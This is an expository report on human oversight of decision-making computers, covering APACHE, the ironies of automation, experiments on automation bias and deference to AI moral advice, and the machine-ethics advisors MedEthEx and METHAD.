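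Friedman and Kahn argued that computers cannot be morally responsible for what they do, because responsibility depends on intention. If a boulder kills a hiker because the ground has shifted, nobody is to blame, but if someone pushed it to kill him, that person is. Intention requires beliefs, desires and understanding. Friedman and Kahn followed the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a computer only manipulates symbols by rules, without understanding what they mean. They concluded that people remain responsible for whatever computers do.

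People can lose sight of that responsibility by seeing themselves as mere parts of a mechanical process, or by seeing the computer as someone who makes decisions and can take the blame. Friedman and Kahn's main example was APACHE, a system for scoring how ill intensive care patients are. Researchers had developed a version that determined when to withdraw life support, though no hospital yet used it. If APACHE switched off the life support itself, both could happen at once. The family would see a machine that had decided to end the patient's life, and the staff could distance themselves from the decision.

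Some of the researchers behind the system wanted it only to advise, and wrote that "computer predictions should never dictate clinical decisions". Friedman and Kahn doubted that this would be enough, because advice could gradually turn into something else:

1. APACHE performs well, and the staff come to trust it.
2. Its recommendations gain authority among doctors generally.
3. Staff begin to act on them more or less automatically.
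4. Even an experienced doctor finds it hard to disagree, because that now means disagreeing with the whole profession.

At that point the computer makes the decisions, although officially a doctor still does. APACHE would have stayed at level 4 on the scale of automation while working much like a machine at a far higher level.

This was a prediction, and Friedman and Kahn had no observations of APACHE in use to support it. Their closest evidence was an experiment with a simulated failure at a nuclear power plant. The operators expected a computer advisor to know that the cooling system had failed, even though the experimenters had explained its limits beforehand. The experiment showed misplaced trust in a computer, but it didn't show a computer slowly gaining authority in a hospital.

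Nor is deference always bad, as Meehl's evidence on prediction showed. The danger is that staff who follow APACHE's recommendation automatically may stop asking what the patient would have wanted. This worry does not depend on Searle's argument, which many philosophers reject. Even if a computer could share the blame, a doctor who no longer felt responsible would be less likely to notice that something was wrong. (Later writers gave the name "responsibility gap" to the case in which no person can fairly take the blame at all.)

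Friedman and Kahn proposed that the people who will use a system should help design it, as nurses had done with a computerised record-keeping system, so that they see themselves as responsible for how it works. That might well help the staff who took part, but it is less clear how it would help those who join the hospital ten years later and find the system already in charge.

### Delegation and abdication

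Friedman and Kahn described how people might lose control without meaning to, while Arthur Kuflik (1999) considered when they may give it up on purpose. In *Computers in Control*, he assumed that computers could become more reliable than people at some important tasks, and asked whether people could then hand those tasks over completely.

He first gave reasons to be cautious about that assumption. Software can fail in ways that no test reveals, because there are too many possibilities to test. One 100-line module had 38 million possible paths, and valid data could take 500,000 of them. One wrong character in a program can be disastrous, whereas a bridge usually still stands if its measurements are slightly off.

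Kuflik's main example of such a failure was the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer patients with radiation. At a Texas hospital, an operator went back to correct a mistaken command, and the machine then delivered a far higher dose than intended. The patient, a 66-year-old man, cried out in agony, but a technician told him that the machine could not have burned him. He later died of the overdose. Kuflik thought the staff should have been alert to the patient and ready to shut the machine down, but he did not conclude that they should have controlled the radiation by hand.

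Being ready to intervene is different from intervening whenever one likes. Suppose, as Kuflik does, that a computer flies airliners more safely than pilots do. A pilot who takes the controls to save 5% of the fuel probably makes the flight more dangerous. But if the plane is heading straight for a mountain, the pilot should take over, since a computer that is more reliable overall can still be less reliable in a situation that people can easily recognise. The mountain is like the broken leg in Meehl's example. Meehl also found that experts see too many such exceptions, so as a sensible precaution against a mistaken pilot, the airline could require two members of the crew to agree.

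Kuflik allowed that people should sometimes give up even this emergency override. But he held that they may never give up "background oversight", the option to review the computer's performance from time to time and take the task away from it. Patients similarly follow a good doctor's advice that they could not have worked out for themselves, but they would leave if the doctor turned up drunk or prescribed something bizarre. Handing over a decision is rational when people have good reason to trust the computer and can still withdraw that trust, but it becomes abdication when they can't withdraw it. He reasoned that anyone competent to give a computer a task must also be prepared to judge later whether the computer should keep it.

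This leaves room for Moor's cars, whose passengers cannot take the wheel, provided that someone reviews the accident figures and can order the cars off the road. It also means that a computer can be the sole decision-maker in every individual case without anyone having abdicated. The philosopher John Ladd was stricter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that people must remain able to step in wherever a computer's error could be disastrous. Still, Moor, Ladd and Kuflik agreed that people cannot responsibly hand over everything to computers.

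Oversight is easier when mistakes are obvious. A pilot can see a mountain ahead, but if a cancer program gave too little weight to lasting harm, the error would show up only in a review of many patients' later lives. The reviewers would need to understand the treatments without the program's help. If the staff had come to rely on the program as Friedman and Kahn feared, the hospital would still have the right to withdraw it but might have nobody who could tell when to do so.

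Some decisions lose their point if a computer makes them, however well it does so. Kuflik imagined a service, "Gift-Perfect", that picks exactly what your mother would like for her birthday, orders it and pays for it from your account. She gets an ideal present, but it no longer shows that you thought about her. For some patients, choosing a cancer treatment may be a little like this, because it is part of deciding how to live. They would want to choose for themselves even if a program could predict their choice. Others would rather leave the choice to someone they trust. Kuflik's account allows this, because he did not think that running one's own life means making every decision alone.

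### From what people should accept to what they will

While philosophers discussed which decisions people should hand over to computers, developers kept building programs to advise on morally difficult matters. By 2008 these included systems that advised on patient care, on who was entitled to social benefits, and even on ethical problems facing medical staff. This raised the more practical question of when, if ever, people would accept a moral judgement from a machine.

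If people would accept a computer's decisions in some circumstances, the problem is urgent even if Weizenbaum was right that they shouldn't, because his argument may not stop them. For example, they might trust a computer because it seems to have no prejudices, although it can reflect those of its designers.

Acceptance of a program's moral judgement would not show that the judgement was sound, or even that people had freely agreed to it. Few people choose entirely for themselves whose moral judgements to follow, since authority, religion and the expectations of others all limit the choice. A patient might agree to treatment A only because everyone at the hospital follows the program and she sees no real alternative.

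## Human factors: what happens to people who supervise machines or take their advice

Friedman and Kahn feared that hospital staff would gradually stop questioning APACHE, but they had not observed this happening. By then, human factors researchers had spent years studying a similar problem in factories and cockpits. Engineers usually kept a person in charge in case the machine failed, and the researchers wanted to know whether that person could still do the job. The answer matters for moral decisions too, because an oncologist with the authority to reject a program's advice protects her patient only if she can tell when to reject it.

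### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can add to, rather than remove, the problems with its human operators. Designers often regard operators as unreliable and try to do without them. But designers make mistakes too, and they leave operators the tasks they don't know how to automate, along with watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

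Taking over from a machine is hard, partly because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of watching a screen, the expert may perform like the beginner. By the time she has to take over, something has probably gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling. She also doesn't know what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time for that.

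Even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can signal problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Employers can make operators log the readings, but a person can copy down figures without taking them in.

Bainbridge saw a more serious difficulty in asking operators to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do. The computer takes more into account and works faster than an operator can, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the operator disagrees, it is unclear whose judgement should prevail. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Given Meehl's evidence, doctors who have to check a formula face the same difficulty.

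Bainbridge doubted that a machine that only advises would avoid these problems, even though the person still makes every decision. Operators who follow advice react more slowly than those who work out the steps themselves, and they get no practice in thinking the problem through. She also cited a study in which people did worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

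The damage may take a generation to show. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on skills their operators had learned by running plants by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. Likewise, an oncologist who chose treatments for twenty years before her hospital bought a program can compare its advice with her own judgement. Her successor may have learned the work with the program, and Kuflik's "background oversight" would then depend on people who have never chosen treatments without it.

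Bainbridge suggested several remedies. Operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Designers could make the computer use methods and a speed that a person can follow, even where that is less efficient. These remedies cost money, which gives an employer who automated to save on labour a reason not to adopt them. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

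*Ironies of Automation* is still influential. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies its argument to human factors engineering itself, which tends to treat variation in how people perform as a liability. The paper argues that few of the field's usual solutions, including training, procedures and automation, would work without that variation.

### Too much reliance and too little

People can rely on a machine too much or too little. Raja Parasuraman, who later helped write the ten-line version of the levels of automation, worked with Victor Riley on terms for this. Their paper *Humans and Automation* (1997) distinguished four things people do with automation.

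| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Operators choose to switch automation on or off | A pilot turns on the autopilot after take-off |
| Misuse | Operators rely on it too much | The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not notice that its navigation system had failed, and the ship drifted off course for a day before running aground |
| Disuse | Operators neglect it or use it too little | Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers |
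| Abuse | Designers and managers automate without due regard for how people will then perform | A hospital buys a cancer program and halves the time its oncologists have for each patient |

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they can far outnumber real alarms even when a machine is quite accurate. Suppose a program checks 10,000 prescriptions, 10 of which are dangerous. If it catches all 10 but also flags 5% of the safe ones, it raises about 510 alarms, of which only about 2% are real. A doctor who learns to ignore the alarms is responding sensibly to her experience, but she will probably miss some of the dangerous prescriptions.

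Parasuraman and Riley pointed out that abuse can lead to both "misuse" and "disuse", even though those terms sound like faults of the operator. If the hospital in the table found that its oncologists were approving whatever the program recommended, the hospital would be at least partly to blame. This was still advice to engineers and managers about performance, but it already assigned some responsibility for an operator's errors to people who didn't operate the machine.

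### Following a machine against the evidence

Automation bias is a form of misuse. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues studied it in flight simulations and distinguished two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong cue from the machine even though other available evidence contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no cue. For instance, a pilot who relies on the autopilot may miss a slow change of altitude that the altimeter shows.

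*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early experiment by Mosier and others in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% did so, even though other cockpit indicators contradicted this advice. Only 25% of pilots made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

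Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick then had people watch gauges while doing a tracking task, with a computer to help them. According to Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, 39 of the 40 participants made errors of commission, although they could have checked the computer's directions. This count doesn't show how often each participant made such errors.

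In another experiment, published in 2000, Skitka and her colleagues told participants beforehand that the computer was highly but not perfectly reliable, while the other indicators were fully reliable. Anyone who noticed a conflict so had no good reason to side with the computer. The researchers concluded that people err mostly to save effort, by relying on the machine's cue instead of looking for themselves. Believing that computers make better decisions was only weakly related to errors of commission.

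If people make errors because they don't check, giving them a reason to check should reduce those errors. Participants who had to justify their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors of both kinds, but those who had to justify only their performance on the tracking task did not improve. People seem to take more care over whatever they expect to have to explain. If a hospital reviews only how many patients its oncologists see, they probably won't check a program's advice very closely.

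Jovchevski and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lyell and others that measured both errors among 120 final-year medical students prescribing drugs in a simulated electronic system. In simple cases, wrong advice increased errors of omission by 33.3% and errors of commission by 65.8%, compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake. Experience does not reliably prevent such errors either, since one of Mosier's studies found that experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

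### The moral buffer

While these experiments measured mistakes, Mary Cummings, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked what happens to a person's sense of responsibility. She argued that an interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the harm they do through it.

1. Distance makes harm easier. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told people to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. By Cummings's account, 70% refused when they could see that person, but only 35% when the person was somewhere out of contact. Someone who launches a missile from a screen 1,000 miles away is more remote still.
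2. People tend to treat a computer as someone who acts. Pilots ask of their flight computers, "Why did it do that?" In interviews with 29 computer science students, Friedman and a colleague found that even they tended to hold computers partly responsible for errors.
3. A person who sees the computer as being in charge can pass the responsibility to it. Cummings thought this would be especially tempting when the computer also seems to be a legitimate authority.

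Small design details can contribute. Cummings described a program for planning missile strikes whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, and objected that it made planning certain death feel like a game. She also shared Friedman and Kahn's worry about APACHE and linked it to automation bias, because overworked staff who have seen many accurate recommendations have a practical and an emotional reason to stop checking them.

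Cummings's evidence is mostly indirect, because Milgram's participants were obeying a person, not a computer, and the students were giving opinions, not making decisions that could hurt anyone. She accepted that police officers and medical staff need some distance to do their jobs. An oncologist who felt every patient's fear as her own would probably not choose treatments any better. The buffer does harm when it stops people from checking a decision or caring how it turns out.

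During the Iraq War in 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Cummings reports that the displays were confusing and often incorrect, that the operators were poorly trained for such a complex system, and that they had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. This kind of time-limited veto is level 6 on the scale of automation. The operators formally had the final say, but they had very little time to question the computer's solution. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, the case involved abuse at least as much as misuse.

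### Negligence and deference

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that what a person does wrong by following a machine against the evidence depends on whether the person looked at that evidence. Automation bias is weak when the person never checks the evidence, and strong when the person sees evidence that the machine is wrong but follows the machine anyway.

They regard the weak form as negligence. A doctor who approves a prescription without opening the patient's record intends no harm, but she should have taken more care. For the strong form, they imagine a radiologist whose program classifies a lump in a patient's lung as benign. The radiologist sees that the lump has irregular, spiky edges and that the patient has smoked heavily, both well-known warning signs. He thinks the lump is probably malignant, but he discharges the patient because he considers the program a better authority than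 himself.

The radiologist looked and understood what he saw, so he was not careless. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that he either acted against his own judgement or had stopped seeing himself as entitled to judge, and so was not fully in charge of what he did. They argue that he also failed in a duty to the patient, because he could justify the discharge only by saying that the program is usually right, which is a fact about the program and not about this patient. Because the hospital kept a person in the process to weigh the reasons in each case, Jovchevski and colleagues think that harm caused by such deference is more troubling than the same harm caused by a machine that openly has the authority to decide.

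A radiologist might be rational to defer to a program if it is right more often than she is when they disagree. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a machine reliably does much better than people at something people cannot check. But they still count some people who deferred out of a lack of self-confidence as biased.

Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and others, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, with and without an AI program's help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts gave up their own view for the program's. This improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues treat the 38 as strong automation bias. But the experts also deferred in the other 29 cases, and they didn't know which estimates would get worse. The result therefore can't show that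 they were wrong to defer in any given case, and the difference between 38 and 29 is too small to show that deferring was a mistake in general.

Another experiment they cite, by Klingbeil and others, is more convincing. Before deciding whether to cooperate in a game, participants studied another player's record and judged whether that player would cooperate. Of those who thought the other player very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. Many participants who received the AI-labelled advice thus acted against a definite view they had formed from the evidence.

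The best answer to the objection is that a person may know something about a particular case that undermines the machine's advice. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a loan officer who knows that a scoring program had little data on people with irregular incomes. If he lets it reject a sound applicant with an irregular income, the program's good general record does not excuse him. This is another case of Meehl's broken leg, and his warning that experts see too many such exceptions applies here too.

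His warning is much weaker when the contrary evidence is about values. Suppose a program recommends surgery for cancer of the larynx because it ranks treatments by survival, but the oncologist knows that her patient is a singer who would accept a higher risk of death to keep her voice. The oncologist can't justify deferring to the program by saying it is usually right, because nobody has tested whether it is right about what this patient values.

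People can also defer to a machine without any bias, to protect themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom didn't think that programs for predicting reoffending were particularly reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced the risk to themselves. Doctors in the United States have the authority to disagree with a program called NarxCare, but the risk may deter them, because those who prescribe more than it recommends may be flagged as overprescribers and could even lose their licence.

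Jovchevski and colleagues also hold that a person is biased only if she could reasonably have recognised the contrary evidence, given her training and the time available. They discuss reports that Israeli analysts in the Gaza war sometimes spent only a few seconds approving a target proposed by an AI system called Lavender. If the analysts had no time to check, they argue, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias. On this view, the blame falls on whoever set the pace rather than on the analysts. The argument also casts doubt on one of their own examples, because they cite the Patriot shootings as automation bias, and those operators had ten seconds.

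Where there is time, they want designers to make it a little harder to accept a recommendation, for instance by prompting users to reflect first. Explanations alone may not be enough. In one study, participants learned that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had, but an explanation of why it might err still increased their trust in it.

### Moral advice from machines

Most of the experiments so far had a right answer, such as which engine was on fire. Someone who gets moral advice has no instrument to check it against, so it matters even more whether she considers its source.

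*Zombies in the Loop?* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2021) tested this in three online experiments with 1,593 people in the United States. Each participant imagined having to favour either a friend or a stranger. In one version they were filling the next place on a waiting list for donated kidneys, and in another they were recruiters who thought the stranger was the better candidate. An advisor told them that it was, or was not, ethically acceptable to favour the friend, and the researchers varied who or what the advisor was.

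| Advisor | Chose the friend when the advisor called it unacceptable | Chose the friend when the advisor called it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial person | 23% | 43% |
| Algorithm imitating impartial people | 20% | 34% |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 21% | 32% |
| Convicted criminal | 28% | 27% |
| Algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 15% | 36% |

Participants ignored the criminal's advice, but the algorithm that imitated criminals influenced their choices about as much as an impartial person did. They seem to have judged the human advisor by his history and the algorithm only by the fact that it was an algorithm. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the researchers tested the criminal after the algorithm, so they did not randomly assign participants between the two. The unexplained algorithm had little effect in the kidney version, the one closest to medicine.

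Afterwards, about three quarters of the participants said they would have judged the same way without any advice. Krügel and colleagues took this as a sign of self-deception, since the advice had clearly had an effect. But even in the last row of the table, the advice changed the share who chose the friend by only 21 percentage points, so most participants could have been right that it made no difference to their choice. They were less accurate about everyone else, because more than half thought the advice had changed most other people's judgement.

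*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, reports four studies comparing moral advice from AI with moral advice from people. In the first, 1,168 people, most of them students, considered nine dilemmas, ranging from choosing between a train and a bus to deciding whether to sacrifice one person to save others. Some participants received advice, with reasons, that they believed came from an AI system or from a human expert, while others received none. Wolff had written the advice in advance, so the "AI" and "human" advice differed only in its label.

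The content of the advice affected participants' choices far more than its apparent source did. Deontological advice, which favoured keeping to a moral rule such as the rule against killing, raised the odds of a deontological choice by 75% when it was labelled as coming from an AI and by 78% when it was labelled as coming from a human expert. For a typical participant and dilemma, the probability of that choice rose from about 42% to 56 or 57%. Utilitarian advice, which favoured the best overall result, had no significant effect under either label.

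The advice had a modest effect overall. People followed the AI's advice 54.8% of the time and the human's 54.1%. With two options, they would have agreed with random advice about half the time. In easier dilemmas, those who received advice felt somewhat less responsible for their choice, which is slight direct evidence for Cummings's moral buffer.

In a later study, participants made their choices first, then saw the advice and chose again. They were considerably more likely to change their minds when the advice opposed their first choice, whether it came from AI or a person. Hospitals sometimes try to protect a doctor's independence by having her record her own opinion before she sees a program's. Wolff's result, like the pathology experiment's, suggests that this won't stop the program from influencing her, though it would record when she changed her mind.

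When a program sways a doctor as much as a human advisor would, the program's influence matters more because the same advice could shift decisions in every hospital that uses it, even though each doctor would still have made her own choice.

### Changing who holds the authority

In these studies, the participant always made the final choice. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, instead changed how much authority the person had. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people without medical training to play a hospital doctor in a pandemic. They had to send each of 16 patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home, with only three intensive care beds and six ward beds. Every participant did this four times, with different patients:

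- alone;
- with a program that gave information and advice;
- with a program that took some of the patients, as the participant chose;
- with a program that decided about all the patients, following ethical guidelines and views the participant had given beforehand on matters such as age.

A medical expert had judged which decisions complied with the guidelines. Participants and the program together complied most often when they divided the patients between them, and next most often when the program advised the participants. When the program decided alone, the results were not significantly better than when participants had no help. Unlike the program, people could look ahead and adapt their aims, for instance by sending a very ill but fairly fit patient to the ward to save an intensive care bed for a sicker patient. More simulated patients also survived under the two shared arrangements than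 when the program decided alone.

Participants felt the least moral burden when the program decided everything, but their ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Cummings would predict roughly this pattern, but a study of 21 people could easily miss a real difference in ratings of control. Everyone worked alone first, so practice may explain some of the later improvement, though not the differences between the three arrangements with a program, which came in random order.

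*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) describes a larger experiment that tested more directly whether people notice how much authority they have. The 72 participants worked with two simulated firefighting robots, one after the other. Each robot estimated how morally sensitive a decision was from facts such as the number of victims, and passed it to the participant if the estimate exceeded a threshold. Participants could also take decisions back from the robot. One robot had a low threshold and left 71% of decisions to the participant, while the other had a high threshold and left 19%. Only 53% of participants noticed the difference.

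The participants nevertheless placed more trust in the moral qualities, such as ethics and sincerity, of the robot that left them more decisions. They trusted both robots about equally to be competent. People may therefore sense a difference without knowing that they have lost most of their authority. The researchers based the thresholds partly on a survey of how comfortable people were with machines making such decisions. Choosing a threshold is a value judgement, because it determines which decisions count as moral enough to need a person.

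Participants also took decisions back more often when the robots showed them the possible consequences of each option than when they saw how much each fact had contributed to the robot's estimate, or no further explanation. The effect was small, but it suggests that a cancer program might show how each treatment could affect the patient's life. An oncologist would then have a reason to ask which outcome the patient would prefer. If she saw only a chart of the laboratory results behind a recommendation, she would have little to object to.

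## Machine ethics and the question of who is responsible, 2004 to 2022

The designers of the simulated firefighting robots assumed that a machine should pass its most morally sensitive decisions to a person. Twenty years earlier, some philosophers and computer scientists had begun to ask whether a machine could handle such decisions itself. They called their field machine ethics and tried to build machines that take moral considerations into account when they act.

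In *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), Allen, Wallach and Smit argued that engineers could no longer foresee everything their machines would do. Hundreds of people might contribute to one system, and perhaps none of them understood how the whole would respond to a new situation. If engineers can't rule out every harmful response beforehand, the machine needs its own way to recognise possible harm and choose accordingly, even if it can't be blamed for the harm it causes.

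Allen and his co-authors used the driverless train as their main example. Such a train might one day have to take either a track with five workers on it or a track with a child. London Underground first tested driverless trains in April 1964, a month after the Ad Hoc Committee sent President Johnson its memorandum on cybernation. Rail workers feared for their jobs, and passengers doubted that the trains were safe. The driverless train thus prompted the economic objection and the worry about handing over control at the same time. Allen and his co-authors expected the worry to persist even if the trains had a good safety record, because passengers would still want human judgement in some emergencies.

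### Four kinds of ethical agent

Moor, who had argued in 1979 that computers should never choose basic values, supported the new field of machine ethics. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) explained four kinds of ethical agent that he had first distinguished a year earlier. The cancer examples in the last column were added for this report.

| Kind | What it means | Moor's example | In cancer care |
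|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions help or harm people, whether or not anyone intended that | A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time | A program that books scans |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built in safety or similar considerations | A cash machine that limits withdrawals | A program that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum |
| Explicit ethical agent | It applies general ethical principles to varied situations and resolves conflicts between them | Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which follow three laws | A program that weighs a patient's wishes against the likely benefit |
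| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements and also has consciousness, intentions and free will | A normal adult human | The oncologist |

Moor thought researchers should aim for explicit ethical agents, because full agents might never exist and implicit ones can do only what their designers anticipated. As the choice between treatments A and B showed, a program that ranks treatments by survival alone contains a value judgement. But it isn't an explicit agent, because it has no information about other values to weigh against survival.

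Some philosophers object to the word "agent". Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that the weaker kinds are not agents at all. Moor did not use the word to let machines take the blame, which makes the objection less important. He thought people could hold a robot causally responsible for what it did and then repair it.

Moor also answered the objection that a machine without consciousness cannot "do ethics" by pointing out that chess programs make good moves without consciousness. The comparison helps only if the quality of a moral decision, like that of a chess move, does not depend on who makes it. Weizenbaum and Thompson had denied this about judges' decisions, because they thought a defendant was owed a judge who could understand what was at stake for her.

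Moor thought that even a competent robot should not always decide. A robot might be able to choose a person's next meal well, for example, but she might justifiably prefer to choose for herself. He also thought robots might distribute aid after a disaster more fairly than people, given how badly the relief effort after Hurricane Katrina had gone. As in 1979, he separated a machine's ability to decide from its power to do so, but he now said more specifically that people might give a machine power over a moral decision when the people available were too biased or incompetent to make it well.

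### Programming morality or teaching it

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2009) described two broad ways to build a moral machine. Both are meant to produce what the book calls "functional morality". According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this means that a machine monitors its behavior and adjusts it to avoid causing harm or neglecting a duty, which doesn't require consciousness.

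In a top-down design, programmers write an ethical theory into the software. *Why Machine Ethics?* had already noted that philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions, or none, and that a machine that had to calculate every consequence of an action would never finish. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns from examples or through a process like evolution, somewhat as children learn right from wrong, though that process doesn't work reliably even with children. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* argues that when the theory is written in, people can better predict what the machine will do and can examine how it reached a decision. Many designs combine the two approaches.

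*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) identified 48 ethical machines that researchers had built or had described in enough detail to build. One of the earliest gave advice about patients who refuse treatment.

### MedEthEx: a rule learned from four cases

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, began with a purely top-down program called Jeremy, after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. For each person an action would affect, Jeremy multiplied the pleasure, from −2 to 2, by its likelihood, which was 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It added up the results for each action and recommended the action with the highest total. An action very likely to please one person greatly and somewhat likely to displease another slightly would score (2 × 0.8) + (−1 × 0.5) = 1.1. The theory behind the program, however, could approve of killing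 one person to save five, which most ethicists reject.

Anderson and her colleagues based their next program, MedEthEx, on the philosopher W. D. Ross's theory that people have several duties and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. Ross relied on intuition to determine which duty is stronger in a given case. They wanted a procedure, and they tried to extract one from cases whose answers ethicists agree on.

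MedEthEx deals with a single dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The health worker must either accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind. The program scores both actions on three duties: avoiding harm, doing good, and respecting the patient's autonomy. Scores run from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. Accepting the refusal scores +2 on autonomy if the patient's decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't, while trying again always scores −1.

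The researchers trained MedEthEx on four cases:

- A patient refuses an antibiotic that would save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. The health worker should accept this.
- A patient refuses a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a passing virus, because he has heard false rumours about it. She should accept this too, since so little is at stake.
- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he has no cancer. She should try again.
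- A patient whom others have long shunned because of a large growth on his face refuses simple surgery to remove it. His doctor thinks he is depressed. She should try again.

The program then searched for conditions that fitted all four right answers and none of the wrong ones. It found the rule in the table below. Each row lists a minimum advantage for each duty, and one action is preferable to another if it meets every minimum in at least one row. A negative minimum means that the action may be worse on that duty by up to that amount.

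| Row | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | any | −2 |
| 4 | any | 3 | −2 |

For the patient who denies that he has cancer, the calculation runs as follows.

| Duty | Try again | Accept | Advantage of trying again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Doing good | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |

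Trying again meets every minimum in row 3, because 2 is at least 1 and −2 equals the autonomy minimum. Accepting has the opposite advantages, −2, −2 and +2, and fails in every row. MedEthEx therefore advises the health worker to try again.

If the patient knows he is dying and refuses because he would rather spend his last months at home, his decision is fully autonomous, so accepting it scores +2 on autonomy instead of +1. The advantages of accepting become −2, −2 and +3, which satisfies row 1. Trying again now fails in every row, so the one-point change in autonomy reverses the advice.

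Under this rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal only if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some avoidable harm or deprive the patient of a great improvement in his life. The program learned the rule from four of the 18 combinations of scores that this dilemma allows, but the rule covers all of them.

The rule also gives a pair of answers that no set of fixed positive weights could give with these scores. Suppose the program gave each duty a constant positive weight, *h* for harm, *g* for good and *a* for autonomy, and added up the weighted advantages. In the religious patient's case, accepting has advantages of −4, −4 and +3, so it wins only if 3*a* is greater than 4*h* + 4*g*. In the cancer patient's case, trying again wins only if 2*h* + 2*g* is greater than 2*a*, which means that 4*h* + 4*g* is greater than 4*a*. Both can't be true, because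 3*a* would then have to be greater than 4*a*. Ethicists who agree on the two cases treat a fully autonomous refusal as decisive, instead of trading autonomy for benefit at a fixed rate, the way the formula for treatments A and B traded survival for quality of life.

Most of the difficulty is then in judging whether a refusal is fully autonomous, and MedEthEx relies on the health worker for the facts. The patient must understand his situation and be free from outside pressure and from internal constraints such as pain, irrational fears and "values that will likely change over time". The last constraint is troubling because the singer who would risk death to keep her voice might well adapt to losing it, as people with a stoma often adapt. An oncologist who favours surgery could honestly describe her refusal as less than fully autonomous, and MedEthEx would then advise him to keep trying to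 persuade her, whereas it would advise him to stop if he described the refusal as fully autonomous.

Anderson and her colleagues started with an advisor for practical reasons. It could serve a few users in limited circumstances, people could supply the facts it needed, the public would accept it more readily, and it could leave the hard cases to its users. They regarded it as a first step toward their long-term goal, a machine that followed ethical principles itself.

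### METHAD: weighing many factors at once

Hospital ethics committees face many dilemmas besides treatment refusals. In *METHAD*, Meier, Hein and colleagues describe a later program that advises on a range of them, and they published a trial of it in 2022. Like MedEthEx, it applies the duties to do good, avoid harm and respect autonomy. It leaves out justice because countries disagree too much about how to share out medical care.

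METHAD uses a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of labelled points with weighted links between them:

1. A user enters 20 facts about the case, such as the patient's capacity to decide, how likely the treatment is to lengthen life, and whether the patient cares more about the length of life or its quality.
2. Each fact raises or lowers the value of the points to which it has a link. Greater capacity raises the value for autonomy, for example.
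3. Each point adds up the influences on it, converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, and passes that number on.
4. The program repeats this until the numbers settle, then gives a result from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

The team used a computer to find the weights instead of setting them by hand. The computer began with random sets, kept and combined those that came closest to the right answers, and made occasional random changes. The answers came from 69 textbook cases. Where a book gave none, the team's ethicists supplied the decision they thought a hospital committee would most likely reach.

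The team repeatedly trained METHAD on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest. With a score of 0.5 or more counted as approval, METHAD agreed with the textbooks and ethicists in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the cases it had not seen. On new cases, which are the relevant test, it was therefore wrong about one time in four by its makers' standard. The trial also does not show how often another hospital's ethicists would have agreed, which had been the problem with MYCIN's first test.

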